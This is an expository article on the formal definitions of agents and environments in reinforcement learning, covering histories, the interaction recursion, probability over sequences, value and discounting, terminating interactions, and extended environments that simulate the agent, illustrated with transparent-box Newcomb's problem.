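# Agents and environments in reinforcement learning: the formal definitions, and environments that take the agent as an input

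## How an agent and an environment generate a sequence

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can learn to act well by trial and error, using numerical feedback on its performance. In the standard setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, the environment responds, and in the general case this continues forever. Both are mathematical functions, and much of the theory depends on what each takes as input. In the ordinary theory, the environment takes the record of everything that has happened so far. In a more recent variant, it also takes the agent itself, so its responses can depend on what the agent would do as well as what it does. Both versions start from the same few definitions.

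### Actions, percepts and histories

The agent and the environment take turns. The agent sends the environment an *action*, chosen from a fixed finite set, and the environment sends the agent a *percept*. A percept consists of an *observation*, which is a signal from a fixed finite set, and a *reward*, which is a number. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are the movements of its motors and the data packets it sends over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors. The reward can come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal. Leike points out that the robot's electronics run at discrete frequencies, so dividing its interaction with the environment into discrete turns is less artificial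 than it looks.

A *history* is a finite alternating sequence of percepts and actions. With $x$ for percepts and $y$ for actions, the history after two full turns is $x_1y_1x_2y_2$. The agent moves next if the history ends in a percept, and the environment moves next if the history is empty or ends in an action.

Introductory accounts usually describe the loop using states instead of observations. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the environment provides a *state*, the agent selects an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a new state. The state should summarize everything the agent needs to make a good choice. An observation may leave out most of that information, and then the agent has to rely on what it remembers.

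### The recursion

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) states the definitions without probabilities. A deterministic *ordinary environment*, written $\mu$, is a function that takes a history that is empty or ends in an action and returns a percept. A deterministic *agent*, written $\pi$, is a function that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action. This function is also called a *policy* when the emphasis is on how actions are chosen. Both functions are defined for every history of the right form, including histories that will never occur.

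Together the two generate an *interaction sequence*. With $\langle\rangle$ for the empty history, it begins

$$x_1 = \mu(\langle\rangle), \qquad y_1 = \pi(x_1),$$
$$x_2 = \mu(x_1y_1), \qquad y_2 = \pi(x_1y_1x_2),$$

and at step $n$ continues with

$$x_n = \mu(x_1y_1\dots x_{n-1}y_{n-1}), \qquad y_n = \pi(x_1y_1\dots x_n).$$

Although each function feeds the other, nothing here is circular, because every term depends only on earlier terms. It also follows that each pair fixes exactly one infinite sequence. There is at least one, since at every turn the function whose turn it is has a value for the history so far. And there cannot be two. Two different sequences would have a first place where they disagree. Everything before that place would be the same in both, so the same function would be returning two different values for the same input, which a function cannot do. (If either party acts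 at random, the pair fixes probabilities over sequences instead.)

To illustrate the recursion, suppose there are two actions, A and B, and the observation never changes, so percepts differ only in their reward. The agent plays A first. After that, it repeats its latest action if the latest reward was 1 and switches if it was 0. The environment gives a reward of 1 if the latest action differs from the one before it, and 0 otherwise, including after the first action.

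| Step | Reward in the percept | Why | Action | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No action yet | A | First move is always A |
| 2 | 0 | A has no predecessor | B | Switch after 0 |
| 3 | 1 | B came after A | B | Repeat after 1 |
| 4 | 0 | B came after B | A | Switch after 0 |
| 5 | 1 | A came after B | A | Repeat after 1 |
| 6 | 0 | A came after A | B | Switch after 0 |

From here on, the actions keep cycling through A, B, B, A, and the reward alternates between 1 and 0. The agent gets about half of the available reward because it repeats any action that was just rewarded, and this environment gives a reward of 0 for repeating an action. An agent that alternated A, B, A, B regardless of reward would receive 1 at every step from the third onward.

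An agent and an environment together generate one sequence, but different pairs can generate the same sequence. For example, an agent that ignores its percepts and repeats the actions A, B, B, A is a different function from the original agent, yet it generates exactly the sequence in the table with this environment. The two agents act differently in an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step, where the original agent always plays A and the other keeps repeating A, B, B, A.

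A single interaction shows only a small part of how an agent is defined. With two actions and two possible percepts, the agent could face 2 different histories at its first move, 8 at its second and 32 at its third, so specifying its first three moves in full takes 42 entries. Three steps with an ordinary environment use 3 of these entries, and the other 39 have no effect on what happens. Those 39 start to matter when an environment receives the agent as an input.

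### Where the definitions come from

The history-based model goes back to Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Hutter describes a deterministic agent and a computable environment as two Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on tapes. Each machine's output tape is the other's input tape. Hutter calls the machines chronological because one must write a symbol before the other can read it. He notes that each pair of machines produces a unique sequence of inputs and outputs. However, the functions these machines compute are partial, because a Turing machine can run forever without writing its next symbol, which stalls the interaction. Alexander and colleagues avoid this by assuming functions that always have a value.

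Hutter also gives each machine a working tape that the other cannot access. The environment can read what the agent writes on the shared tape, but not the computation that produced it. This assumption no longer holds when an environment receives the agent as an input.

In 2007, Legg and Hutter used the same framework to define a measure of intelligence, an agent's weighted average performance over a collection of environments. Alexander and colleagues build on that measure and on Hutter's 2004 book. Unlike Hutter, they have the environment move first and, for simplicity, make both the agent and the environment deterministic. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) still begins from histories, policies and environments of the same kind, with probabilities in place of single outputs.

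Some conventions vary between papers, but most of the differences matter little. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines histories so that either the agent or the environment may go first, then has the agent go first and calls the decision "ultimately benign". It also leaves reward out of the exchange, so swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. Hutter had already seen this symmetry in his two machines and remarked that reward breaks it. In the formal sense, then, an environment is whatever exchanges actions and observations with the agent, so it need not be a place and could be another agent.

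### Why the input is the whole history

A deterministic agent that chooses each action from its latest percept alone never gets a reward of 1 in the environment in the table. Suppose it plays action A whenever that percept carries reward 0. The first two percepts both carry reward 0, so it plays A twice. The environment gives reward 0 for repeating an action, so the agent plays A again, and so on at every later step. An agent that remembers its own last action can get a reward of 1 at every step from the third.

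Remembering one action is enough in that example, but no fixed amount of memory is enough for every environment. If an environment gives a reward of 1 exactly when A and B have occurred equally often, the agent may need to know the difference between the two counts, which can grow without limit. The general definition therefore passes on the entire history. Statisticians call a summary of the past *sufficient* if it loses nothing relevant to the future. According to Leike, the history is a sufficient statistic in general reinforcement learning, and there is no simpler one.

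Most of the field works with a restricted case, the *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. Researchers call this observation a state. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2006) uses a slightly looser definition, in which the next percept may also depend on the latest reward.

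The environment in the table is not an MDP in either version. The latest percept is the same, with reward 0, whether the agent has just played A twice or B twice, but playing B next earns 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The environment becomes an MDP if each observation reports the agent's latest action. The reward rule stays the same, but the latest observation and the new action now determine the next percept. So whether a problem is an MDP depends on what its designer includes in the observation. Leike mentions the Atari video games on which researchers test learning algorithms. Most of these games are deterministic MDPs once the last four frames are combined into a single percept.

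When the observation leaves out part of the state, the usual model is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The next hidden state depends only on the current one and the agent's action, and the agent receives a percept that depends on the hidden state. In Leike's formulation the percept depends on nothing else, so the original environment from the table needs five hidden states: a starting state and, for each of the two actions, one for when that action has just followed a different one and one for when it has not. The agent sees only the reward and has to infer the rest.

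Definitions of a POMDP usually require the set of hidden states to be finite, which excludes some environments. The environment that compares the counts of A and B needs infinitely many states, and Ryabko and Hutter construct another environment that no finite POMDP can model. Leike observes that if infinitely many states are allowed, any environment becomes a POMDP when the histories themselves are taken as the states. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the MDP as a special case of dependence on the full history.

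In this general setting, a history grows at every turn, so the same history never occurs twice within one interaction, and an agent might never get to try a second action in the same situation. Algorithms for MDPs, by contrast, typically rely on visiting each state many times. The general definitions also allow every kind of environment, including ones in which past experience is worthless, so any guarantee that an agent will learn requires extra assumptions about which environments it may face.

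Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, accept this drawback. They study agents that should keep learning indefinitely, and they object mainly to the assumptions that usually accompany MDPs and POMDPs, such as the assumption that an agent can return to states it has left. The real world allows no such resets. Their example is that a reader can never return to the state they were in before reading the sentence. And if an environment has one fixed best policy, learning ends once the agent has found it. They therefore place almost no conditions on the environment and judge an agent afterwards by how much better some change to its policy would have done in the situations it actually met. They concede that this standard does not, in general, rank one agent above another, which is a considerable loss. Their argument for the history-based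 definition seems sound, but it does not show that learning becomes any easier without the assumptions.

Bowling and Elelimy also help with an ambiguity in the word "policy". In an MDP, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, so much of the literature uses the word for a function from states to actions. A learning agent changes that function over time. They split the agent into three parts: a map from histories to the agent's own representation of state, a policy from those states to actions, and a learning rule that picks the policy based on the history so far. Together, these parts again form a function from histories to actions. An agent in the sense of the recursion is therefore a fixed function $\pi$, even when its policy in the narrow sense changes at every step. All of its learning is captured by how the output of $\pi$ varies with the history.

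### The agent and the program that computes it

A function only pairs inputs with outputs, but a physical agent has to compute the outputs with limited memory and before the next percept arrives. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) distinguishes the function from its computation.

Their *agent function* takes the sequence of percepts so far and returns an action. It is, in their words, "an entirely abstract entity". An *agent program* is code, and it does not receive the whole sequence. It receives one percept at a time and keeps an internal state between steps. The machine that runs it, which they call the architecture, is itself a function $M$. In one time step it takes the program $l$, the current internal state $i$ and the current percept $o$, and returns a new internal state and an action:

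$$M(l, i, o) = (i', a).$$

The program's agent function gives the action the program outputs after each possible sequence of percepts, starting from its initial state. Russell and Subramanian write this function as $\mathit{Agent}(l, M)$.

The agent in the table needs very little internal state. A program can store its latest action, or a mark that there has been none, and apply the rule to that and the latest reward. A wasteful program could store every percept and replay the whole interaction at each step to work out its latest action. Given enough time and memory, the two programs compute the same agent. On a real machine they may not, because each time step allows only a finite number of instructions. If a program has not reached a decision by the end of the step, the machine outputs a null action or repeats the previous one. As the history grows, the wasteful program will eventually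 miss this deadline and from then on implement a different function, so the resulting agent depends on both the program and the machine.

Russell and Subramanian call a function *feasible* for a machine $M$ if at least one program running on $M$ implements it. They distinguish this from computability, which requires only that some program eventually return the right output, whereas a feasible function's output must also arrive at the right time. For any given machine, some functions are not feasible.

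They illustrate the gap with chess under tournament rules on an ordinary personal computer. One agent function maximizes the expected number of points against a population of grandmasters, and they claim that no program on that computer implements it. One can write a program that searches the game to the end and picks the best move in each position, but it ignores the clock and loses on time. Elsewhere they say such a program may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Although it picks the best moves, it implements the wrong agent function because the passing of time is among the percepts.

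Memory also limits which functions an agent can implement. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has about 67 million bits, so it can hold at most two to the power of 67 million different programs. That number is finite, but there are infinitely many functions from histories of unlimited length to actions, even if there are only two actions. Russell and Subramanian conclude that a designer should look for the best program for a given machine and set of environments rather than for the best function. This standard, which they call *bounded optimality*, compares only programs that the machine can run.

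Their agent function takes only percepts, while the agent in the recursion takes percepts and actions. In an ordinary environment, this difference doesn't matter for a deterministic agent, because the full history can be reconstructed from the function and the percepts. The first action follows from $x_1$, the second from $x_1$ and $x_2$, and so on. However, only a function that also takes actions can specify what the agent would do after an action it would never have taken.

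In the software that Alexander and colleagues use for their experiments, an agent keeps its experience in memory, much like Russell and Subramanian's internal state, and receives only the latest observation when it has to act. A separate training routine takes an earlier observation, an action, a reward and the next observation. Whoever calls the routine supplies the action, which need not be one the agent would have chosen. The caller can therefore train a copy of the agent on a past that the agent would never have produced, and then see what the copy does next.

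## Random agents and environments

A random agent takes the same histories as a deterministic one but returns a probability for each action instead of a single action. Likewise, a random environment returns a probability for each percept. A deterministic agent or environment is the special case in which, after each history, one output has probability 1. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) write $\pi(y\mid h)$ for the probability that the agent takes action $y$ after history $h$, and $\mu(x\mid h)$ for the probability that the environment sends percept $x$. They also limit rewards to a finite set of rational numbers between −1 and 1, so there are only finitely many percepts.

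### The probability of a history

For a history $h$, the agent's factor, $P^\pi(h)$, is the product of the probabilities that the agent gives to the actions in $h$. The environment's factor, $P_\mu(h)$, is the product of the probabilities that the environment gives to the percepts in $h$. $P^\pi_\mu(h)$ is the probability that the agent and environment produce $h$ when they interact.

The exact definition builds a history one symbol at a time. All three numbers are 1 for the empty history. If a percept $x$ follows the history $g$, then

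$$P^\pi(gx)=P^\pi(g),\qquad P_\mu(gx)=P_\mu(g)\,\mu(x\mid g),\qquad P^\pi_\mu(gx)=P^\pi_\mu(g)\,\mu(x\mid g).$$

If an action $y$ follows $g$, then

$$P^\pi(gy)=P^\pi(g)\,\pi(y\mid g),\qquad P_\mu(gy)=P_\mu(g),\qquad P^\pi_\mu(gy)=P^\pi_\mu(g)\,\pi(y\mid g).$$

The probability of a history is then the product of the two factors:

$$P^\pi_\mu(h)=P^\pi(h)\,P_\mu(h).$$

The proof is by induction on the length of $h$. For the empty history the equation reads $1=1\cdot 1$. Now suppose it holds for $g$, and a percept $x$ comes next. Then

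$$P^\pi_\mu(gx)=P^\pi_\mu(g)\,\mu(x\mid g)=P^\pi(g)\,P_\mu(g)\,\mu(x\mid g)=P^\pi(gx)\,P_\mu(gx).$$

The middle step uses the assumption about $g$, and the last uses the fact that a percept leaves the agent's factor unchanged. If an action comes next, the same argument works with the roles swapped.

For example, suppose the first percept is always the same and has reward 0. The agent then chooses R with probability 0.8 and L with probability 0.2. The environment gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 after R and 0.2 after L. Otherwise the reward is 0.

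| Action, then reward | Agent's factor | Environment's factor | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, then 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| R, then 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| L, then 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| L, then 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The expected reward is 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76. The last column adds up to 1, but each of the two factor columns adds up to 2, so neither factor is a probability distribution over histories. The environment's factors form a distribution only when the action is fixed (0.9 and 0.1 for R, 0.2 and 0.8 for L).

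We learn very little from the product form alone, because any distribution over alternating sequences can be factored this way. The important property is that $\mu$ stays the same when the agent changes, since it takes only the history as input. If a second agent chooses R with probability 0.5, the history "R, then 1" has probability $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, and only the first factor is different.

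As in the deterministic case, $\pi$ is defined even on histories the agent would never produce. Alexander and colleagues note that this convention simplifies many definitions but means they need an arbitrary rule to define mixtures of several agents.

### From finite histories to infinite sequences

Some questions concern the whole infinite sequence, such as whether the agent ever stops playing L. We can't always answer them by adding up the probabilities of single sequences, because each sequence may have probability 0. If the agent in the example faces the same choice at every turn, it plays R at each of the first $n$ turns with probability $0.8^n$, which approaches 0 as $n$ grows. We therefore assign probabilities to sets of sequences. The simplest of these is a *cylinder*, the set of all infinite sequences that begin with a given history $h$, and its probability should be $P^\pi_\mu(h)$.

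These assignments have to fit together. The cylinder of $g$ consists of the cylinders of all its one-symbol continuations, so their probabilities must add up to that of $g$. They do, because

$$\sum_x P^\pi_\mu(gx)=P^\pi_\mu(g)\sum_x\mu(x\mid g)=P^\pi_\mu(g),$$

and the same calculation works for actions.

Two standard theorems turn such assignments into a single distribution over infinite sequences. Kolmogorov's theorem starts from distributions over finite sequences. It requires that the distributions over longer sequences agree with those over shorter ones, as they do here, and that the set of possible values at each step meet a mild condition, which finite sets and the real numbers both satisfy. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem starts from the probabilities of each next step given the steps before it. In *The Statistical Compass*, Cui (2026) pairs Ionescu-Tulcea with countable products and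 Kolmogorov with uncountable ones, which arise when time is continuous. Either theorem works for an interaction in discrete turns.

In Marion's version (*A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib*, 2025), each rule is a *Markov kernel*, a measurable function from everything up to step $n$ to a probability distribution for step $n+1$. Measurability is automatic when there are finitely many inputs. With no other condition on the possible values, the theorem guarantees that exactly one distribution over infinite sequences agrees with the kernels on every finite stretch. Here the kernels alternate between $\mu$ and $\pi$. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) applies the theorem to a similar alternation in optimisation, where one kernel generates the next point from the record so far and another generates a value at that point.

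The proof starts with events that depend on only finitely many symbols, since their probabilities are already known. Carathéodory's extension theorem extends these probabilities to everything that can be built from such events by complements and countable unions. The theorem requires that if $A_1, A_2, \dots$ are events that each depend on only finitely many symbols, each is contained in the one before, and no sequence belongs to all of them, then their probabilities tend to 0.

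Suppose they don't, and every $A_n$ has probability at least some $\varepsilon>0$. For each possible first symbol, take the probability of $A_n$ given that the sequence starts with that symbol. This probability never increases as $n$ grows. If it eventually fell below $\varepsilon$ for every first symbol, then, since there are finitely many symbols, some $n$ would put all of these probabilities below $\varepsilon$. The probability of $A_n$ is a weighted average of them, so it would be below $\varepsilon$ too, which contradicts the assumption. So for at least one first symbol, the probability is at least $\varepsilon$ for every $n$. Fix that symbol, choose a second in the same way, and continue forever.

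The result is an infinite sequence that belongs to every $A_n$. Each $A_n$ depends on finitely many symbols, so once those are fixed, its probability is either 0 or 1. The probability is at least $\varepsilon$, so it must be 1. The existence of this sequence contradicts the assumption that no sequence belongs to all the events. Marion uses the same construction for arbitrary spaces, with an integral in place of the finite average. The distribution is unique because two distributions that agree on all cylinders also agree on every event built from them.

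When both parties are deterministic, this distribution gives probability 1 to the single sequence that the recursion generates.

### Environments as responses to action sequences

An environment can also be defined by fixing the actions in advance and giving the distribution of the percepts. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, define an environment in this way, as a family of functions that take $n$ actions and return a distribution over sequences of $n$ percepts. In their setup the agent moves first. If the environment moves first, $n$ percepts respond to only $n-1$ actions, and the two definitions are related by

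$$\mu(x_1\dots x_n \,\Vert\, y_1\dots y_{n-1})=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\mu(x_k\mid x_1y_1\dots x_{k-1}y_{k-1}).$$

The right-hand side is the environment's factor $P_\mu$.

Not every family of distributions over percepts comes from an environment. The family must satisfy the *chronological condition*, which for $n\geq 2$ says

$$\sum_{x_n}\mu(x_1\dots x_n \,\Vert\, y_1\dots y_{n-1})=\mu(x_1\dots x_{n-1} \,\Vert\, y_1\dots y_{n-2}).$$

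The action $y_{n-1}$ appears on the left but not on the right, so it cannot affect the percepts that came before it. A family in which the first reward is 1 if the first action is R and 0 if it is L violates this condition, because the probability that the first reward is 1 depends on an action the agent takes afterwards. This is true even though each action gives a valid distribution over percepts. No function from histories to percepts can produce this family, because the environment has to send the first percept before the agent acts.

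To get back from the family to one-step probabilities, divide:

$$\mu(x_n\mid x_1y_1\dots x_{n-1}y_{n-1})=\frac{\mu(x_1\dots x_n \,\Vert\, y_1\dots y_{n-1})}{\mu(x_1\dots x_{n-1} \,\Vert\, y_1\dots y_{n-2})}.$$

This works only if the denominator is positive. The original function specifies one-step probabilities even after percepts that the environment would never send, but the family does not determine them. This difference never affects an interaction with any agent.

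The double bar does not denote conditional probability. The probability of $B$ given $A$ is the probability that both occur divided by the probability of $A$, so a percept's probability given an action requires a probability for the action, which an environment alone doesn't supply. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use the established name "chronological conditional semimeasures" for such families but warn that these families do not specify conditional probabilities. Leike later replaced "conditional" with "contextual" for this reason.

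The two readings can give different probabilities. Suppose the environment picks a first reward of 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss, and the agent plays R after 1 and L after 0. The conditional probability that the first reward was 1, given that the agent played R, is 1, because the agent plays R only after a reward of 1. With the double bar, the probability of a first reward of 1 is ½ whether the action is R or L, because the action is an input and carries no information about the coin.

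The single bar in $\mu(x\mid h)$ is closer to ordinary conditioning. When $h$ has positive probability, $\mu(x\mid h)$ equals the conditional probability of $x$ given $h$. But it is also defined when the agent would never produce $h$, where the usual ratio would be $0/0$.

### Value and convergence

The *value* of an agent in an environment is its expected total reward. To define it, Alexander and colleagues first take the expected total after $t$ turns,

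$$V^\pi_{\mu,t}=\sum_{h\in X_t}R(h)\,P^\pi_\mu(h),$$

where $X_t$ is the set of histories with $t$ percepts and $t$ actions, and $R(h)$ is the sum of the rewards in $h$. The value $V^\pi_\mu$ is the limit of these numbers as $t$ grows, if there is one.

The total often has no finite limit. If the R-or-L example continues in the same way, each turn adds another 0.76 and the total grows without limit. A total can also stay bounded without converging. Alexander and colleagues give the example of an environment where the reward for the agent's $t$-th action is always $(-1)^t$. The running total goes −1, 0, −1, 0 and so on, whatever the agent does, so no agent has a value in this environment.

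One remedy is *discounting*, which multiplies the reward for the $t$-th action by a weight $\gamma_t\geq 0$. If the weights have a finite sum and rewards are bounded, the discounted total converges. With $\gamma_t=2^{-t}$, the alternating rewards add up to −½ + ¼ − ⅛ + … = −⅓, and the repeated R-or-L example has a value of 0.76.

The choice of weights determines how far into the future rewards matter. Leike measures this by the *effective horizon*, the number of upcoming steps that hold all but a small fraction of the remaining weight. With geometric weights $0.95^t$, the next 59 steps always hold at least 95 percent of the remaining weight. With weights $1/t^2$, the horizon grows over time and is roughly 19 times the current step number, or about 1,900 steps at step 100.

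Alexander and colleagues restrict the environments instead of choosing weights. They call an environment *well-behaved* if its probabilities are rational numbers that a Turing machine can compute and every agent's value in it is between −1 and 1. Any discounting then has to happen inside the environment. With a finite set of rewards, the environment can't keep giving smaller and smaller positive rewards forever, but it can give rewards with smaller and smaller probability. In the R-or-L example, it could give a reward of 1 for the $k$-th action with probability $0.9\cdot 2^{-k}$ after R and $0.2\cdot 2^{-k}$ after L. The agent's value is again 0.76, and every agent's value lies between 0.2 and 0.9. However, rewards soon become very rare, so an agent that learns from them gets much less information than it would under discounting.

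The restriction to well-behaved environments is severe when the agent and environment are both deterministic. An infinite sum of terms from a finite set converges only if all the terms are 0 from some point on, so the agent eventually receives only rewards of 0.

Discounting allows every environment with bounded rewards, but it imposes the same time preference on all of them, and someone has to choose that preference. Requiring environments to be well-behaved avoids this choice and lets each one have its own timescale, but it excludes some very simple tasks. For example, an environment that gives a reward of 1 for every R is not well-behaved, because an agent that always plays R has an infinite total reward, even though one that always plays L has a value of 0. It is also impossible to confirm from a finite record that an environment is well-behaved, since its later rewards might add up without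 limit.

The two approaches also differ in whether a best agent exists. Leike cites Lattimore and Hutter's theorem that, under discounting, every environment with bounded rewards and finitely many actions and percepts has a deterministic optimal policy. Without discounting, a well-behaved environment may have no optimal policy. Suppose the agent can claim a prize once, claiming it with the $n$-th action gives a reward of 1 with probability $1-2^{-n}$, and all other rewards are 0. Waiting another turn always improves the odds, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so for every agent there is a better one. With discount weights $0.9^n$, the best time to claim is the third action, which gives an expected discounted reward of about 0.64.

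### Interactions that may stop

In the definitions so far, the environment always sends another percept. But a program that computes an environment, such as one of Hutter's Turing machines, can run forever without producing its next output, and no algorithm can identify all the programs that do this. Theories that include every program that might compute an environment therefore need probabilities for the next percept that can add up to less than 1.

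A *semimeasure* $\nu$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each finite sequence $s$, subject to

$$\nu(s)\geq\sum_a \nu(sa),$$

where $a$ runs over the possible next symbols. The difference between the two sides is the *semimeasure loss* at $s$. For environments, the chronological condition weakens in the same way: the sum over the last percept may be smaller than the probability of the earlier percepts, but not larger.

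*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the loss as the probability that the agent dies. If no percept arrives, the agent never gets another turn. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows that this interpretation is mathematically consistent. If $\nu$ is 1 for the empty sequence, there is exactly one probability distribution over finite and infinite sequences together in which $\nu(s)$ is the probability of a sequence that begins with $s$. The loss at $s$ is then the probability that the sequence ends at $s$. The proof relies on Carathéodory's theorem, as with the infinite sequences above.

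A simple example uses the symbols 0 and 1. It assigns 1 to the empty sequence and $2^{-(n+1)}$ to each sequence of length $n\geq 1$. Each possible first symbol then has probability ¼, so with probability ½ there is no first symbol. If there is a first symbol, the sequence continues forever with probability 1.

Wyeth and Hutter also consider interpreting the missing half as ignorance. A hypothesis may fail to predict the next symbol even though there will be one, so the probability that the first symbol is 0 could be anything from ¼ to ¾. A third option, *Solomonoff normalisation*, rescales the predictions to add up to 1, which here gives ½ for each symbol. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match a real chance of death. They also recover the standard value function under the ignorance interpretation, using the Choquet integral, which generalises expected value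 to probabilities that don't add up to 1. So a theory's use of the standard value function doesn't settle which interpretation is right.

Two formulas for value that normally agree can give different values when an interaction can stop. The standard formula counts every reward the agent receives before the end. The older *iterative* formula counts only histories in which the interaction is still running at some late step, and takes the limit as that step goes to infinity. In another example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes action 2, the interaction ends with probability ½ before the reward arrives. With discount weights $2^{-t}$, always taking action 1 has a value of 1 under either formula. Always taking action 2 has a value of ⅔ under the standard formula and 0 under the iterative one, because the probability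 of surviving forever is 0. Leike and Hutter prefer the standard formula, which makes near-optimal behaviour easier to approximate by computation.

Under the standard formula, stopping has the same value as receiving reward 0 forever. Martin and colleagues prove this by adding a special percept with reward 0 that repeats forever once it appears, and assigning it the probability missing from the semimeasure. Every policy has the same value in the new environment as in the old one.

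The choice of zero point for rewards therefore matters. When an interaction never stops, subtracting a constant from every reward lowers the discounted value of all policies equally, so their ranking stays the same. When it can stop, only rewards received before the end are lowered. In the example, if 3 is subtracted from each reward, always taking action 1 has a value of −2 and always taking action 2 has a value of −⅓, which reverses their order. Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an optimal agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has positive value, the agent avoids any action that is certain to end the interaction at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can.

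## Environments that take the agent as an input

An ordinary environment takes only the history as input, so it stays the same when one agent replaces another. An *extended environment* has a second input, the agent itself. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander and colleagues define it as a function $\mu$ that takes an agent $\pi$ and a history that is empty or ends in an action, and returns a percept. The recursion otherwise stays as it was:

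$$x_1=\mu(\pi,\langle\rangle),\qquad y_1=\pi(x_1),$$
$$x_n=\mu(\pi,x_1y_1\dots x_{n-1}y_{n-1}),\qquad y_n=\pi(x_1y_1\dots x_n).$$

$\pi$ stands for the whole function, so a percept can depend on what the agent would do in situations that never occur. This is not circular, because the agent is fixed before the interaction starts, and each agent-environment pair again generates exactly one sequence.

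When the agent and environment are both deterministic, the history is a redundant input, because the environment could compute it from $\pi$ and the number of the current turn. Alexander and colleagues keep it because it makes the definition look like the ordinary one, and because the environment could not compute the history this way if either party acted at random.

In *Pseudo-visibility*, Alexander and Pedersen (2021) trace the idea of an environment that simulates the agent back to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor, published by Robert Nozick in 1969. They also point out that this idea reverses a familiar technique, in which a game-playing program simulates its environment to plan.

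### With one agent, nothing changes

Take any extended environment $\mu$ and hold the agent $\pi$ fixed. The function

$$\mu_\pi(h)=\mu(\pi,h)$$

takes only a history, so it is an ordinary environment, and $\pi$ generates the same sequence with $\mu_\pi$ as with $\mu$. It follows that no agent can tell from its own record of percepts and actions that its environment is an extended one. Some ordinary environment always fits the record equally well.

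The difference between ordinary and extended environments appears only when we compare agents. Two agents $\pi$ and $\rho$ both face $\mu$ in an ordinary environment, but in an extended environment $\pi$ faces $\mu_\pi$ and $\rho$ faces $\mu_\rho$, which can be quite different. We can think of an extended environment as a list of ordinary environments, one for each agent. If all the entries are the same, the extended environment is an ordinary one with an unused input.

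An extended environment can send different first percepts to different agents before any of them has acted, which an ordinary deterministic environment cannot do because its only input at that point is the empty history.

### Why rewinding is not enough

Alexander and colleagues argue that an ordinary environment cannot get the same effect by backtracking. It could send the agent down one path, record what the agent does, return to its own earlier state, and send the agent down a second path, but the agent would still remember the first path.

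Suppose an agent plays A unless its history contains two different observations, in which case it plays B. The environment must determine the agent's response to F as a first observation, then start the real interaction with E. If the environment can simulate the agent, it computes $\pi(F)=A$ and sends E, and the agent plays A. If it can only rewind its own state, it sends F, the agent plays A, and the environment rewinds and sends E. The agent's history now contains both F and E, so it plays B. Rewinding restored the environment's state but not the agent's history, so the second action is the value of $\pi$ at a history that includes F, rather than at E alone.

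Rewinding works on an agent that chooses each action based only on its latest percept. For other agents, the environment would also have to erase the agent's memory, which would already require the kind of access to the agent that the extended definition grants.

Running an agent's program to simulate it can alter the agent, which can't happen when the agent is a mathematical function. Alexander and Pedersen give the example of a policy that chooses actions with a pseudo-random number generator, whose internal state advances at each call. A second call with the same observation may then return a different action, so the simulation no longer shows what the agent would have done. They fix this by giving each policy its own generator and updating that generator only when the policy is trained.

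### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Box A contains \$1,000. Box B contains either \$1,000,000 or nothing. Both boxes are transparent, and the agent may take B alone or take both. A perfect predictor has filled B only if the agent would take B alone after seeing that it is full.

As an extended environment, this needs one simulation:

$$\mu(\pi,\langle\rangle)=\begin{cases}(0,\text{full}) & \text{if } \pi((0,\text{full}))=\text{B only},\\ (0,\text{empty}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

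The first percept has reward 0 and shows the agent what is in box B. The second percept's reward is the dollar amount the agent took, divided by two million to keep every value between −1 and 1. All later rewards are 0. Only the agent's first action matters, so there are four cases.

| If B is full, takes | If B is empty, takes | Sees | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| B only | B only | Full | \$1,000,000 |
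| B only | Both | Full | \$1,000,000 |
| Both | Both | Empty | \$1,000 |
| Both | B only | Empty | \$0 |

The second and third agents differ only in how they respond to a full box. The third agent never sees a full box, yet how it would respond to one costs it \$999,000. This loss could not be explained from a record of the third agent's behaviour, because the agent always finds B empty and takes both boxes, as the second agent would if it found B empty.

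No deterministic agent gets \$1,001,000, although the rules specify that payment for taking both boxes when B is full. If we hold the first agent fixed, the resulting $\mu_\pi$ is an ordinary environment in which box B is full and taking both boxes would pay \$1,001,000. But an agent that takes both boxes there is a different agent, and box B is empty for that agent in the extended environment.

Random agents can sometimes collect the larger sum. Suppose the predictor runs a single simulation that uses separate random numbers, and the agent takes B alone with probability $p$ on seeing it full and takes both boxes on seeing it empty. Its expected payoff in dollars is

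$$1{,}000{,}000\,p+1{,}000\,(1-p^2).$$

With $p=½$ this is \$500,750. The payoff grows with $p$ up to $p=1$, so the agent gains nothing by gambling on the predictor's mistakes.

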